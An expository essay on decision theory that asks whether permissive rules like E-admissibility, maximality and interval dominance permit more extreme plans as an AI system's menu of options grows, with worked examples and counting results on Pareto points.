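# Do permissive decision rules allow more extreme options as AI systems become more capable?

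## The decision rules and the dispute about them

An option is anything an agent can choose, including a whole plan, and the menu is the set of options open to the agent at one time. A decision rule sorts the menu into options the agent may choose and options it may not. The standard rule in economics, and in much of artificial intelligence, is maximisation. The agent has one utility function, which ranks options numerically, and chooses whichever option scores highest. Permissive rules instead use a set of utility functions, each an acceptable interpretation of the values the agent is meant to serve, and allow every option that the set as a whole does not rule out.

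Philosophers and statisticians developed these rules for human choosers, mostly with short menus of options. An AI system that can devise its own plans has a long menu, which grows as the system becomes more capable. On one view, permissive rules will then allow increasingly drastic and harmful plans, because a long menu will include a drastic plan that one of the acceptable functions ranks first. On the opposing view, a long menu also includes better plans, and many of the drastic plans are inferior to them.

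### Why an agent might have several utility functions

Sometimes one utility function is right but nobody knows which, and sometimes no single function is right. Isaac Levi (1999) made the same distinction for probabilities in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*. A person with an imprecise judgement is committed to one definite probability but cannot say what it is, whereas a person with an indeterminate judgement may know her own mind and declines to settle on a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes Levi's reason for declining, which is that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. The same is true of values. Someone who cares about livelihoods and wildlife may have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other, in which case anyone who assigned her a rate would be making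 it up.

Disagreement between people is another source. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who must decide jointly whether to stay in a war, withdraw in phases or leave at once. George ranks staying first and leaving at once last, and Tony ranks them the other way round. Levi proposes that they retreat to the views they share and treat both rankings as permissible, at least until further inquiry settles the matter. Here they differ only over probabilities, but Levi treats differences over values in the same way.

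*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies the idea to the training of language models. Developers commonly show a person two answers and make her pick one. If she holds two competing utility functions and each answer does better on a different one, her pick may change from one week to the next. A system that assumes she has a single utility function will then treat her as erratic, even though she is being reasonable. Benavoli and colleagues want people to be able to report that two answers are incomparable. A system that accepts such reports needs more than one utility function to represent them.

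### Three rules and how they nest

M is the menu of options, and U is the admissible set, which contains every utility function that counts as acceptable. Option b dominates option a if it scores higher on every admissible function, that is, if u(b) > u(a) for every u in U. The three rules exclude options under different conditions.

| Rule | Option a stays open if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | a scores highest, or ties for highest, on at least one admissible function | some u in U has u(a) ≥ u(b) for every b in M |
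| Maximality | no option on the menu dominates a | no b in M has u(b) > u(a) for every u in U |
| Interval dominance | a's best score is no lower than any option's worst score | max u(a) ≥ min u(b) for every b in M, with max and min taken over U |

The options that a rule leaves open on a given menu form its permitted set, and the three permitted sets nest. If an option scores highest on some function, no rival beats it on that function, so no rival dominates it. Everything E-admissible is therefore maximal. If an option's best score falls below a rival's worst score, the rival beats it on every function and so dominates it. Everything maximal therefore survives interval dominance. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives the general proof. (He first discards any option that a rival matches everywhere and beats somewhere, a refinement that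 matters only when scores are exactly equal.)

An example with a small menu of options shows how the two stricter rules differ. A council must decide what to do with a valley, and it admits two utility functions, one for livelihoods and one for wildlife.

| Option | Livelihoods | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|
| Quarry the whole valley | 10 | 0 |
| Close the valley to all use | 0 | 10 |
| Small quarry beside a small reserve | 4 | 4 |

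The scores come from a betting example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003). Here they are multiplied by ten, and the two utility functions replace the example's two states of the world. E-admissibility permits the full quarry and the closure but excludes the compromise, because it comes first on neither function. Maximality permits all three, because the compromise beats the quarry on wildlife and the closure on livelihoods. Interval dominance also permits all three.

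Showing how all three rules differ takes at least four options. An option that is maximal but never comes first needs two rivals that beat it in different cases, and an option that interval dominance keeps but maximality rejects must be a fourth. Troffaes gives an example with six options from the rules' original setting. An agent can bet on a coin and knows only that the chance of heads is between 28% and 70%.

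| Option | Pays on heads, on tails | Expected score at 28% | Expected score at 70% | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | all three |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | all three |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | all three |
| 4 | 0.5, 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | none |
| 5 | 2.35, 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality and interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1, −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance only |

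Each possible chance of heads gives every bet an expected score, and so acts as one utility function over the bets. Option 6 is a slightly greedier version of option 1, and option 1 has the higher expected score at every chance in the range. Maximality therefore excludes option 6. Interval dominance keeps it, because its best score of 2.78 is above the best guaranteed score on the menu, which is option 5's 2.35. Interval dominance compares only the options' ranges of scores, so it ignores the fact that options 1 and 6 do well and badly at the same chances of heads.

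Interval dominance is attractive because it requires little computation. Troffaes counts 2n expected-score calculations for a menu of n options, compared with n² − n for maximality. For a thousand options, that is 2,000 calculations compared with 999,000. He suggests using interval dominance as a first filter before applying a stricter rule. *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Decision Making with Lower Previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) tested this filter with three algorithms for finding maximal options and found that it helped only one of them.

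Option 3 comes first only when the chance of heads is between 40% and two thirds. Option 2 comes first at 28% and option 1 at 70%, so E-admissibility permits option 3 only because the admissible set includes the chances in between. A set that contains every weighted average of its members is called convex. Adding the averages changes nothing for maximality or interval dominance, because an option that beats another on two functions also beats it on any average of them, and averaging can't raise an option's best score or lower its worst. Under E-admissibility, adding the averages can make a compromise permissible. In the valley, any weighting of livelihoods against wildlife gives either the quarry or the closure at least 5, so a compromise that scores 4 on both is still ruled out. A compromise that scores 6 on both would be permitted, because it comes first under equal weights. Levi (2006)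 defends convexity partly because he thinks a middle option should be ruled out when everyone places it nearer to the worst option than to the best, and permitted when everyone places it nearer to the best.

Levi proposed E-admissibility in "On Indeterminate Probabilities" (The Journal of Philosophy, 1974). Troffaes also credits 1952 work by the statistician I. J. Good, and Schervish and colleagues see a precursor in L. J. Savage's work on group decisions. According to Levi, the word "maximal" comes from Amartya Sen's work on social choice. Peter Walley brought the maximality rule into statistics in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. For interval dominance, Troffaes cites a 2003 paper on diagnosing dementia from incomplete data.

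Most of this literature states the rules for a set of probabilities and a single utility function, as in the coin example. Levi's more general version pairs every permissible probability with every permissible utility function, and each pair yields one expected-utility function over the options. E-admissibility and maximality depend only on these expected-utility functions, so it doesn't matter to either rule whether the variety came from beliefs or from values. Benavoli and colleagues write both rules directly for a list of utility functions. The two rules largely coincide if the agent can also choose by lottery, say by tossing a coin between two options.

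### Extreme options and Goodhart's law

An extreme option scores very high on at least one admissible utility function and very low on at least one other. Quarrying the whole valley is extreme in this sense. But "very low on wildlife" has no meaning until someone fixes a common scale for the utility functions, which utility theory does not supply. As Levi points out, the zero and unit of a utility scale are free choices, as they are for a thermometer. Multiplying every wildlife score by a hundred and then subtracting seven would not change how the function ranks the options.

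Maximality and E-admissibility don't need a common scale across functions, because they only compare scores on the same function. Interval dominance does need one, because it compares one option's best score, which may be for livelihoods, with another option's worst score, which may be for wildlife. This problem doesn't arise in the coin example, where all the expected scores use the same utility scale.

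Levi fixes the scale for George and Tony by giving each man's best option 1 and his worst option 0. This works for a fixed menu but badly for a growing one. If the agent discovers a catastrophic plan, that plan becomes the new 0 and the other options move up towards 1. An option that used to look extreme can then look moderate, even though the option itself hasn't changed. Any claim that permitted options become more or less extreme therefore needs fixed anchors. The status quo, meaning what results if the agent does nothing new, could serve as 0, and some familiar good outcome could serve as 1. Choosing the anchors is itself a value judgement, and people who disagree about the functions may well disagree about the anchors too.

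Much of the worry about long menus draws on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the intended objective) to stop tracking that objective when someone optimises it strongly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Similarly, when schools are judged on exam results, the results rise at first because pupils learn more, and later because teachers drill for the exam. Under a permissive rule, each admissible utility function may be a proxy, and choosing the top scorer from a longer menu optimises that proxy more strongly. E-admissibility permits the top scorer under every function in the set, so for each proxy it permits the option on which that proxy is most likely to mislead.

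### The argument and the opposing claim

The argument that permissive rules become more dangerous with capability has four premises.

1. Greater capability enlarges the menu: the agent keeps its old options and finds new ones.
2. Enlarged menus contain radical options, with outcomes far from anything on the smaller menu.
3. At least one admissible utility function ranks one of these radical options highest.
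4. All three rules permit any option that ranks highest on an admissible function.

It follows that the rules permit a radical option. The fourth premise is secure, since it only restates E-admissibility and the nesting. But the conclusion is weaker than the worry. A cheap cure for malaria would be radical, and it might score well on every function anyone would admit. The argument establishes harm only if the radical option is also extreme, meaning that it scores very low on some other admissible function. It establishes the "more and more" part of the worry only if the second and third premises hold each time the menu grows.

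Half of the third premise holds for any finite menu. Some option scores highest on each function, and that highest score cannot fall when new options are added. So the permitted set of a more capable agent always includes, for every admissible function, an option that does at least as well on that function as anything the agent could do before. Whether these options score low on other functions depends partly on the world and partly on the functions. For example, the function for livelihoods will favour ever larger quarries if more stone is always better, but not if the valley needs only a limited number of jobs. Troffaes notes that all three rules permit fewer options as the set of probabilities shrinks, and the same is true of the set of utility functions. A designer who admits outlandish functions as a precaution therefore makes the third premise much easier to satisfy.

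Permissive rules should be compared with ordinary maximisation. An agent with a single utility function must choose the highest-scoring option, however extreme, while an agent with several utility functions can usually choose another option. If the argument is sound, it shows that permissive rules fail to forbid extreme options, but showing that they are worse than ordinary maximisation would take a separate argument.

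The opposing claim starts from the same growth in the menu.

1. Greater capability enlarges the menu.
2. Enlarged menus also contain better-designed options, and some of these score higher than a given extreme on every admissible function, including the one that favoured it.
3. Maximality and E-admissibility exclude an option as soon as another option dominates it.
4. An option that a rule has excluded stays out, however much further the menu grows.

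On this view, adding options to the menu removes extreme ones from the permitted set, so an agent with a larger menu may be permitted fewer extreme options, or milder ones. The fourth premise, that an option ruled out on a small menu stays ruled out when the menu grows, is a theorem. Levi (1999) records it for both rules as a standard consistency property of choice. It holds because whatever ruled the option out on the small menu is still there on the large one. Any extreme option that the rules newly permit must therefore be new to the menu.

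The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which is demanding. A good compromise does not rule out the full quarry, because the full quarry is still best for livelihoods. An option dominates the full quarry only if it is better for both livelihoods and wildlife. A smaller quarry would not meet this condition, but a narrow shaft under untouched woodland would if it let engineers extract more stone at lower cost. The third premise also has a gap, because it leaves out interval dominance. That rule permits option 6 in the coin example, an extreme bet, even though another bet dominates it.

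Under E-admissibility, adding an option can also rule out the moderate one. If George and Tony can choose only between staying and a phased withdrawal, the rule permits both, since George ranks staying higher and Tony ranks phased withdrawal higher. Suppose they can also leave at once, and both place phased withdrawal nearer to their worst option than to their best. Phased withdrawal then doesn't come first for George, for Tony or on any average of their valuations, so E-admissibility permits only staying and leaving at once. Levi accepts this result and considers it a merit of the rule. Maximality permits all three options.

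The argument and the opposing claim are logically compatible. Some new options may be extremes that no other option dominates, while others may dominate extremes that the agent already had. The dispute is about which effect is greater, and general premises about larger menus do not settle that.

### Number, extremity and choice

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: how many options the rules permit, how extreme those options are, and whether the agent will choose an extreme one.

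The number of permitted options is a poor guide to danger. A more capable agent may find a thousand slightly different layouts for a park, all mild and none dominating another, and its permitted set will grow without becoming more extreme. The number also depends on how finely one divides up plans, since digging on Tuesday and digging on Wednesday can count as one option or two. George and Tony show the converse, that a permitted set can become more extreme without growing. E-admissibility permits two options both before and after the menu grows, but only the first pair includes a moderate one.

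A permissive rule may allow an extreme option without the agent choosing it. In Levi's account, a rational agent must choose an E-admissible option, but expected utility allows any of them, so the choice among them must depend on something else. Levi's own theory, as Schervish and colleagues describe it, applies E-admissibility first and then other considerations, such as how secure an option is. Benavoli and colleagues cite research that explains much human behaviour by a similar two-stage procedure, in which people first identify the maximal options and then choose among them by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness.

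The secondary step can make the same permitted set harmless or dangerous. Suppose one of a thousand permitted plans is extreme. An agent that picks at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing it each time, but about a 63% chance of choosing it at least once in a thousand choices. An agent that picks the plan with the best worst-case score will reject the extreme plan whenever a milder one has a higher worst-case score. If training has biased the agent towards the one function that ranks the extreme plan first, it will choose that plan every time.

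## A small menu that grows one option at a time

A council has to choose a plan for another valley, and again it admits two utility functions, one for livelihoods and one for wildlife. Each plan has a pair of scores, livelihoods first, on scales that stay fixed as the menu grows. The status quo scores (0, 0). The council starts with three plans. A mixes farms and woodland and scores (5, 5), B has more farmland and scores (6, 3), and C has more woodland and scores (3, 6). All three dominate the status quo, so the council can set it aside.

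Its planners then find four more plans, one at a time:

- D (20, −100) is an open-cast mine that poisons the river.
- F (20.5, −10) is the same mine with a treatment plant, which cleans the water and recovers some saleable metal.
- G (21, 7) is a business park whose rents pay for new wetland.
- H (40, −500) drains the whole river basin for intensive farming.

The table shows the permitted set at each step. E-admissibility has two columns because the set it permits can change if weighted averages of the two functions are also admissible.

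| Menu | Maximality | E-admissibility, two functions | E-admissibility, averages too | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| D added | A, B, C, D | C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| F added | A, B, C, F | C, F | A, C, F | A, B, C, D, F |
| G added | G | G | G | D, F, G |
| H added | G, H | G, H | G, H | D, F, G, H |

D is the best plan for livelihoods, so every rule permits it despite the damage to the river. F beats D on both functions, so maximality and E-admissibility no longer permit D, but F is now the best plan for livelihoods and is permitted. G beats every option found so far. H is found next, and the rules permit it alongside G because it scores 40 for livelihoods.

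Under maximality, the lowest wildlife score in the permitted set goes from 3 to −100, then to −10, 7 and −500. Adding an option lowers it at some steps and raises it at others, so each side of the dispute can find a step that supports its view. Other numbers would give a different sequence. Counting theorems address how many options remain permitted on average.

Suppose we average the two scores, with weight w on livelihoods and 1 − w on wildlife. A scores 5 at every weight, B scores 3 + 3w and C scores 6 − 3w. A comes first when w is between one third and two thirds, although it is not the best plan for either livelihoods or wildlife alone. D scores 120w − 100, so it comes first only when w is above about 0.88, and B still comes first between two thirds and 0.88. F is much milder than D and comes first over a wider range of weights. It scores 30.5w − 10 and overtakes A at about 0.49, whereas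 B would overtake A only at two thirds. B then never comes first, so E-admissibility excludes this moderate plan, which was still admissible when D was added. Rescaling either function would change these weights, but not which plans come first at some weight.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, use a theorem by David Pearce (1984) that connects B's exclusion with lotteries. Applied to utility functions, the theorem shows that if an option comes first on no weighted average of the functions, some lottery over the other options beats it on every function. Here a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of F scores (6.55, 3.5), against B's (6, 3). A defender of B can reply that nobody has offered the council a lottery. Bradley raises the general form of this objection in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, asking why an option should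 count as a bad choice from one menu because it would be a bad choice from a larger menu that includes lotteries.

Interval dominance does worst on the final menu. G's lower score is 7, above the best scores of A, B and C, so the rule excludes all three. The best scores of D, F and H are above 7, so the rule keeps every extreme option, including the untreated mine.

Ordinary maximisation could do better or worse than the permissive rules, depending on the function being maximised. An agent that maximised livelihoods alone would have to choose B, D, F, G and H in turn. An agent that maximised the equal-weight average would choose A, A, F, G and G, so it would never choose D or H.

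### Excluded options stay out

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) retells a story it attributes to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner who can have apple or blueberry pie chooses apple. When the menu also includes cherry, the diner switches to blueberry. This violates Amartya Sen's property alpha, also known as Chernoff's axiom, which says that adding options to a menu can't turn a rejected option into a chosen one.

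P(M) is the set of options the rule permits on menu M, and N is a larger menu that contains all of M. Property alpha requires that any option in M that belongs to P(N) also belongs to P(M). Equivalently, if the rule excludes an option on M, it also excludes that option on N, which is the fourth premise of the opposing claim.

- **Maximality.** If the rule excludes a from M, some b in M dominates a. N also contains b, so a stays out.
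- **E-admissibility.** If the rule excludes a from M, then for each admissible function some option in M scores higher than a. N contains all those options, so a comes first on no function there either.

Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, show that interval dominance has the property too.

Once F is available, D stays excluded under both maximality and E-admissibility, whatever options are discovered later. Only new plans can join the permitted set when the menu grows, so a safety team that has checked every permitted plan on the old menu only needs to check the new ones, provided that the admissible functions haven't changed.

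The result doesn't cover menus that shrink. If the business park's investors withdraw before anyone builds it, maximality permits A, B, C and F again, as well as H, which it already permitted. D stays out only because F is still available. Changing the functions can also restore an excluded option, for instance if the council admits a third function on which D beats F. Bradley also points out that a further rule for choosing among the permitted options can violate property alpha, even when the original rule satisfies it.

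One good new option doesn't usually remove all the others from the permitted set. When an agent maximises a single function, a new option that beats one of the top options beats all of them. But when F removes D, C stays because it is good for a different reason. Bradley accepts this as a natural feature of choosing by several standards. The opposing claim may therefore need a separate better option to replace each extreme.

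The two rules also exclude options differently. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) proves that comparisons between pairs of options completely determine what maximality permits. If maximality excludes a plan, there is always a single plan that is better. E-admissibility can exclude a plan even when no single plan is better. With only the two functions, it permits A when the only alternative is B or the only alternative is C, but not when both are available. Bradley counts this against E-admissibility.

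### Wasteful and efficient extremes

Maximality removes wasteful extremes, which are those that another available option beats on every admissible function, but it leaves efficient ones. D, the untreated mine, is wasteful because it scores 90 points lower than F for wildlife and no higher for livelihoods. Until G appears, F is an efficient extreme because any plan that does better for wildlife does worse for livelihoods.

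A plan that almost dominates D doesn't rule it out. Suppose the planners had found a plan that scored (19.9, 100) instead of F. Both rules would still permit D, even though the new plan would be 200 points better for wildlife and only a tenth of a point worse for livelihoods. Bradley has a similar case with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. If that sum is a penny and the coin is fair, the single-toss bet is worth 50p and the ten-toss bet about 1p. But the single-toss bet doesn't dominate the ten-toss bet, because the ten-toss bet is worth a penny more if the coin always lands heads or never does.

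E-admissibility can remove an extreme option that no other option dominates, but this is not always an improvement. Suppose the planners had found H right after D. With only the two functions, D would have dropped out because it was no longer best for livelihoods, and a plan that loses 500 wildlife points would have replaced one that loses 100. With averages, D would have stayed alongside H, since D ranks first when w is between about 0.88 and 0.95.

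Whether an extreme is wasteful depends on what else is available. H is efficient for now, but finding a plan that scored (41, 2) would make it wasteful. The opposing claim is strongest in cases like this, where an extreme may look efficient only because the agent hasn't yet found anything better. Further search will remove those extremes, but not the ones that reflect a real conflict between livelihoods and wildlife at the limit of what anyone can achieve.

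Neither rule requires a permitted option to meet a minimum score on the functions that rank it low. If H's wildlife score dropped from −500 to −5,000,000, H would still come first for livelihoods, so E-admissibility and the two more permissive rules would still permit it. The same is true of any option that comes first on an admissible function. A moderate option has less protection. If A's wildlife score fell from 5 to 2 on the original menu, B would dominate it.

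### When no later extreme can get in

G dominated every plan known when it was added, but it couldn't rule out H, because a later plan could score more than 21 for livelihoods. For each function u, let s(u) be the highest score on u among all plans the agent could ever find. If no plan on the menu reaches s(u), a later plan that does will be permitted, however badly it scores on the other functions.

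If an option reaches the ceiling s(u) on every function u, no later option can beat it on any of them, and it dominates every new option that falls below all the ceilings. Under maximality, a finite menu excludes every such new option only if one option on it reaches every ceiling. Otherwise, a new option could fall just below all the ceilings and still be close enough to them that no single option on the menu beats it on every function.

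A tie can keep H on the menu. Suppose the ceilings are 40 and 7 and the planners find a plan that scores (40, 7). It beats H by 507 points on wildlife but ties with it on livelihoods, so it doesn't dominate H under the strict definition. Troffaes would remove H in a preliminary step that deals with such ties. That step becomes important if the council caps a function. For example, if livelihoods above 20 no longer count, G scores (20, 7) and H scores (20, −500), so H stays unless the council adopts the step.

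Keeping out only extreme options can require less than keeping out every newcomer. With two functions and ceilings of 40 and 7, plans at (40, 6) and (39, 7) are together enough to keep out extremes. Any newcomer below both ceilings loses to (40, 6) if it does badly for wildlife, and to (39, 7) if it does badly for livelihoods.

With three functions, one plan at each ceiling may not be enough to exclude an extreme new option. Plans at (40, 0, 0), (0, 40, 0) and (0, 0, 40) together reach the ceiling of 40 on every function, but none dominates a new option at (39, 39, −500). Maximality permits that option, and so does E-admissibility if averages are admissible. A single plan at (40, 40, 40) would exclude it.

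That condition is strict because it requires the functions to agree on a best option. If an agent had found such an option, it would make the same choice by maximising any one of the functions, ties aside.

### Searching in stages

An agent with a very long menu can't compare everything at once. It may examine one batch of options, keep those that its rule permits, and then do the same with the next batch. The result doesn't depend on the batches if the rule is path independent:

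P(M ∪ N) = P(P(M) ∪ P(N)).

The left side applies the rule to both batches together, while the right side applies it to each batch separately and then again to the options it keeps. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) credits the condition to Charles Plott's 1973 work. Benavoli and colleagues treat a version of it as a minimal requirement of rational choice and report that maximality and E-admissibility satisfy it.

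Huntley and Troffaes, drawing on Sen, split path independence into property alpha and a deletion property, under which deleting excluded options doesn't change which of the remaining options the rule permits. On a finite menu, the deletion property is easy to prove for both rules. Under maximality, if the option that dominates option a is excluded, another option dominates it, and following the chain upwards leads to a permitted option that also dominates a. Under E-admissibility, the top-scoring option on each function is always permitted, so deleting excluded options doesn't change the score that a has to match.

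Suppose the batches are {A, B, C}, {D, F} and {G, H}. Maximality keeps A, B and C from the first batch, F from the second, and both G and H from the third. When it is applied again to those six options, only G and H remain, the same result as on the full menu. Searching in small stages therefore gives no protection against H, whatever the order, but it also doesn't let in any extreme option that a complete comparison would have excluded.

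Planning one decision at a time raises a further problem, because the agent may discard parts of plans before comparing whole plans. Huntley and Troffaes study backward induction, which settles the last decisions first. In one of their examples, a walker decides whether to take a waterproof and whether to buy a newspaper first to check the forecast. She has six complete plans. She starts by deciding what she would do after each forecast, which eliminates three of the four plans that involve buying the newspaper. Comparing the remaining three plans gives the same answer as comparing all six.

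They prove that this always works for maximality and E-admissibility when the agent has a suitable set of probabilities and one utility function. It can fail for interval dominance. Suppose X is worth exactly 1 and Y is worth between 2 and 3, so the rule excludes X. One plan gives a 50% chance of X and another gives a 50% chance of Y, and both otherwise yield Z, which is worth between 1 and 3. The plan with X is worth between 1 and 2, and the plan with Y is worth between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance permits both plans, but backward induction has already excluded X.

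Path independence also assumes that the agent remembers every permitted option from earlier stages. Suppose it remembers only H from the final menu and then comes across D again. D is better than H for wildlife, so maximality permits it. F and G both dominate D, but the agent has forgotten them.

Practical search methods have this weakness. Multi-objective optimisation looks for options that no other option dominates, where one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Its algorithms usually store the best candidates in an archive of limited size. Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao (2023), in *Multi-Objective Archiving*, describe a common rule that removes dominated candidates first and then candidates with many close neighbours. In their illustration, an archive with room for three drops a good candidate to make space for a more isolated one,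 and later accepts a candidate that the discarded one dominates. They also review earlier work which found that the archiving methods in two well-known algorithms, NSGA-II and SPEA2, can leave an archive worse than it was before.

A rule that prefers isolated candidates will often favor extreme options, because they tend to be isolated. If it could keep only three of A, B, C and D, it would drop A, which lies between B and C, and keep the mine. *Impact of diversity on bounded archives for multi-objective local search* (2026) still treats high diversity as necessary for an archive to represent the available trade-offs well.

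Other archives remove a candidate only when a newcomer dominates it. According to Li and colleagues, this prevents the archive from getting worse, but the stored candidates may crowd into a small part of the range. If such an archive were already full with A, B and C, it would reject D and F because neither dominates any of the three. G would then replace all three, leaving two places free, and H could take one.

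## Counting which options survive in large menus

Someone who picks the council's plans by hand can make the permitted set milder or more extreme. Drawing the plans at random removes that freedom, and probability theory then gives the average number of plans each rule permits. Mathematicians have studied this count for decades, mostly for other purposes. They call an option that no other option dominates a Pareto point.

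Suppose the planners draw n plans at random, that each plan's wildlife score is independent of its livelihoods score, and that no two scores tie. List the plans from best to worst for livelihoods. No plan dominates the first. The second escapes only if it beats the first for wildlife, which has a chance of one half. The kth plan escapes only if it has the highest wildlife score of the first k plans, which has a chance of 1/k. Maximality therefore permits, on average,

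1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

plans. The sum is about 7.5 for 1,000 plans and 14.4 for a million. It grows like ln n, the natural logarithm of n, so a menu a thousand times longer adds only about seven permitted plans. Individual menus vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 for 1,000 plans and 3.6 for a million. The distribution of the scores doesn't matter, because dominance depends only on their order.

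The same argument works for a third function, such as public health. List the plans from best to worst for health. The kth plan is undominated if none of the plans above it beats it for both livelihoods and wildlife, so its chance is the average number of undominated plans on a two-function menu of k plans, divided by k. If E(d, n) is the average number for n plans and d functions, then

E(d, n) = E(d − 1, 1)/1 + E(d − 1, 2)/2 + ... + E(d − 1, n)/n.

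| Admissible functions | Permitted by maximality, of 1,000 | Permitted by maximality, of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 (0.75%) | 14.4 (0.0014%) |
| 3 | 28.8 (2.9%) | 104 (0.01%) |
| 5 | 157 (16%) | 1,880 (0.19%) |
| 10 | 765 (77%) | 103,300 (10%) |

The number of permitted plans rises with the length of the menu in every row, while their share of the menu falls, so each side of the dispute is right about one of these quantities.

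For a fixed number of functions d, the average number of plans that survive from a menu of n grows like (ln n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!. Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel studied this count in 1966, as did Bentley and colleagues in 1978, and *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) restates the formula. When there are many functions, the formula is accurate only for enormous menus. For ten functions and 1,000 plans, it gives 99, but the exact average is 765.

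### Most permitted options are later excluded

The number of permitted plans rises slowly, but the plans in the permitted set are replaced quickly. Suppose the planners find plans one at a time, in random order. When they have found a million, maximality permits 14.4 on average, and each of these is equally likely to have come at any point in the search. The average number that came from the first thousand is 14.4 divided by 1,000, or about 0.014, so there is at most a 1.4% chance that any plan permitted among the first thousand is still permitted. With ten functions the turnover is slower, and about 103 of the 765 plans permitted among the first thousand remain.

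A method from *Multivariate records based on dominance* (2010) gives the total number of plans that maximality ever permits. It treats the time of discovery as an extra function. A plan is undominated when found if no earlier plan beats it on every function, which is the same as being undominated when earliness also counts as a merit. With two functions, the number of plans ever permitted is therefore the three-function count in the table. On average, during a search of 1,000 plans, maximality permits 28.8 at some point and later excludes 21.3 of them. During a search of a million, it permits 104 and later excludes 90.

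These figures support the opposing claim, since under property alpha all of those plans stay excluded permanently. But an exclusion can depend on a single rival. On a two-function menu of 1,000 plans, about 6.5 plans have exactly one rival that dominates them, nearly as many as the 7.5 that have none. (The kth plan in the livelihoods list has exactly one such rival if its wildlife score is the second highest among the first k plans. For k of at least 2, the chance of this is again 1/k.) An agent that overlooks or forgets one good plan can therefore end up permitting several inferior ones.

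### How extreme the permitted options are

To measure extremity, suppose both scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve), with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best livelihoods score on the menu then averages 3.24 for 1,000 plans and 4.86 for a million. This is also the highest livelihoods score among permitted plans, and it rises with menu size, as expected from the argument against permissive rules.

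The lowest wildlife score in the permitted set, by contrast, does not tend to fall as the menu grows. With two functions, it always belongs to the plan that is best for livelihoods. Every other permitted plan is worse for livelihoods, so it must be better for wildlife, or the top plan would dominate it. Because the two scores are independent, the top plan's wildlife score is a single random draw. On both menus, it averages 0 and falls below −1 about 16% of the time. The gap between the top plan's two scores widens from 3.24 to 4.86 only because its livelihoods score rises.

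Compromises also improve as the menu grows. The plan with the highest equal-weight average scores about 2.3 on each function when there are 1,000 plans, and about 3.4 on each when there are a million. A typical extreme from the smaller menu, at (3.24, 0), scores lower on both functions than a typical compromise from the larger one, at (3.4, 3.4). The larger menu also has a new extreme at about (4.86, 0), which no plan dominates.

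Adding functions lowers the worst permitted score. With three functions, maximality permits any plan that is undominated for livelihoods and wildlife alone, whatever its health score. There are on average 7.5 such plans on a menu of 1,000 and 14.4 on a menu of a million, and one of them has the worst health score in the permitted set. That score averages about −1.35 on the smaller menu and −1.7 on the larger one. With ten functions, it averages about −3.1 and −4.3. The worst plan on the whole menu averages −3.24 and −4.86, so with ten functions maximality permits plans that are almost as bad for wildlife as any the planners have found.

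A score of 0 on this scale means average among the possible plans, and the average plan may be much worse than the status quo. If most random changes to a valley would harm its wildlife, then a plan with an average wildlife score does harm, and a plan at (4.86, 0) is more dangerous than it looks. The normal distribution also has thin tails. If the scores had heavier tails, the best plans on a long menu would be far more extreme.

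### The other two rules on the same menus

When the admissible set contains only two functions, E-admissibility permits the best plan for each, so it permits two plans on almost any random menu. When the set also contains their weighted averages, we can count the permitted plans by plotting each plan as a point, with livelihoods on the horizontal axis and wildlife on the vertical axis. A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose their convex hull. Each corner of the hull is the plan farthest in some direction. The corners that face up and to the right are the best plans for some weighting of the two functions, so E-admissibility permits them.

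Rényi and Sulanke showed in 1963 that for independent normal scores the hull's average number of edges approaches 2√(2π ln n), a result surveyed in *Random Convex Hulls and Extreme Value Statistics* (Majumdar, Comtet and Randon-Furling, 2009). *On sequences of convex records in the plane* (Godrèche and Luck, 2024) gives the exact average number of corners as √(4π), or about 3.54, times the average highest score among n normal draws. That makes 11.5 corners for 1,000 plans and 17.2 for a million. On average, a quarter of the hull's edges face up and to the right, and a chain of edges has one more corner than it has edges, so E-admissibility permits about 3.9 plans on the smaller menu and 5.3 on the larger one.

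Interval dominance permits far more plans. On a menu of n plans, the plan with the best guaranteed score is roughly in the top 1/√n of plans on both functions. About 2/√n of all plans, or roughly 2√n plans, score that high on at least one function, which is enough for the rule to permit them. The exact average number permitted is very close to √(πn) − 1.

| Rule, with two independent functions | Permitted of 1,000 | Permitted of a million |
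|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility, two functions only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| E-admissibility, averages too | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Maximality | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Interval dominance | 55 | 1,771 |

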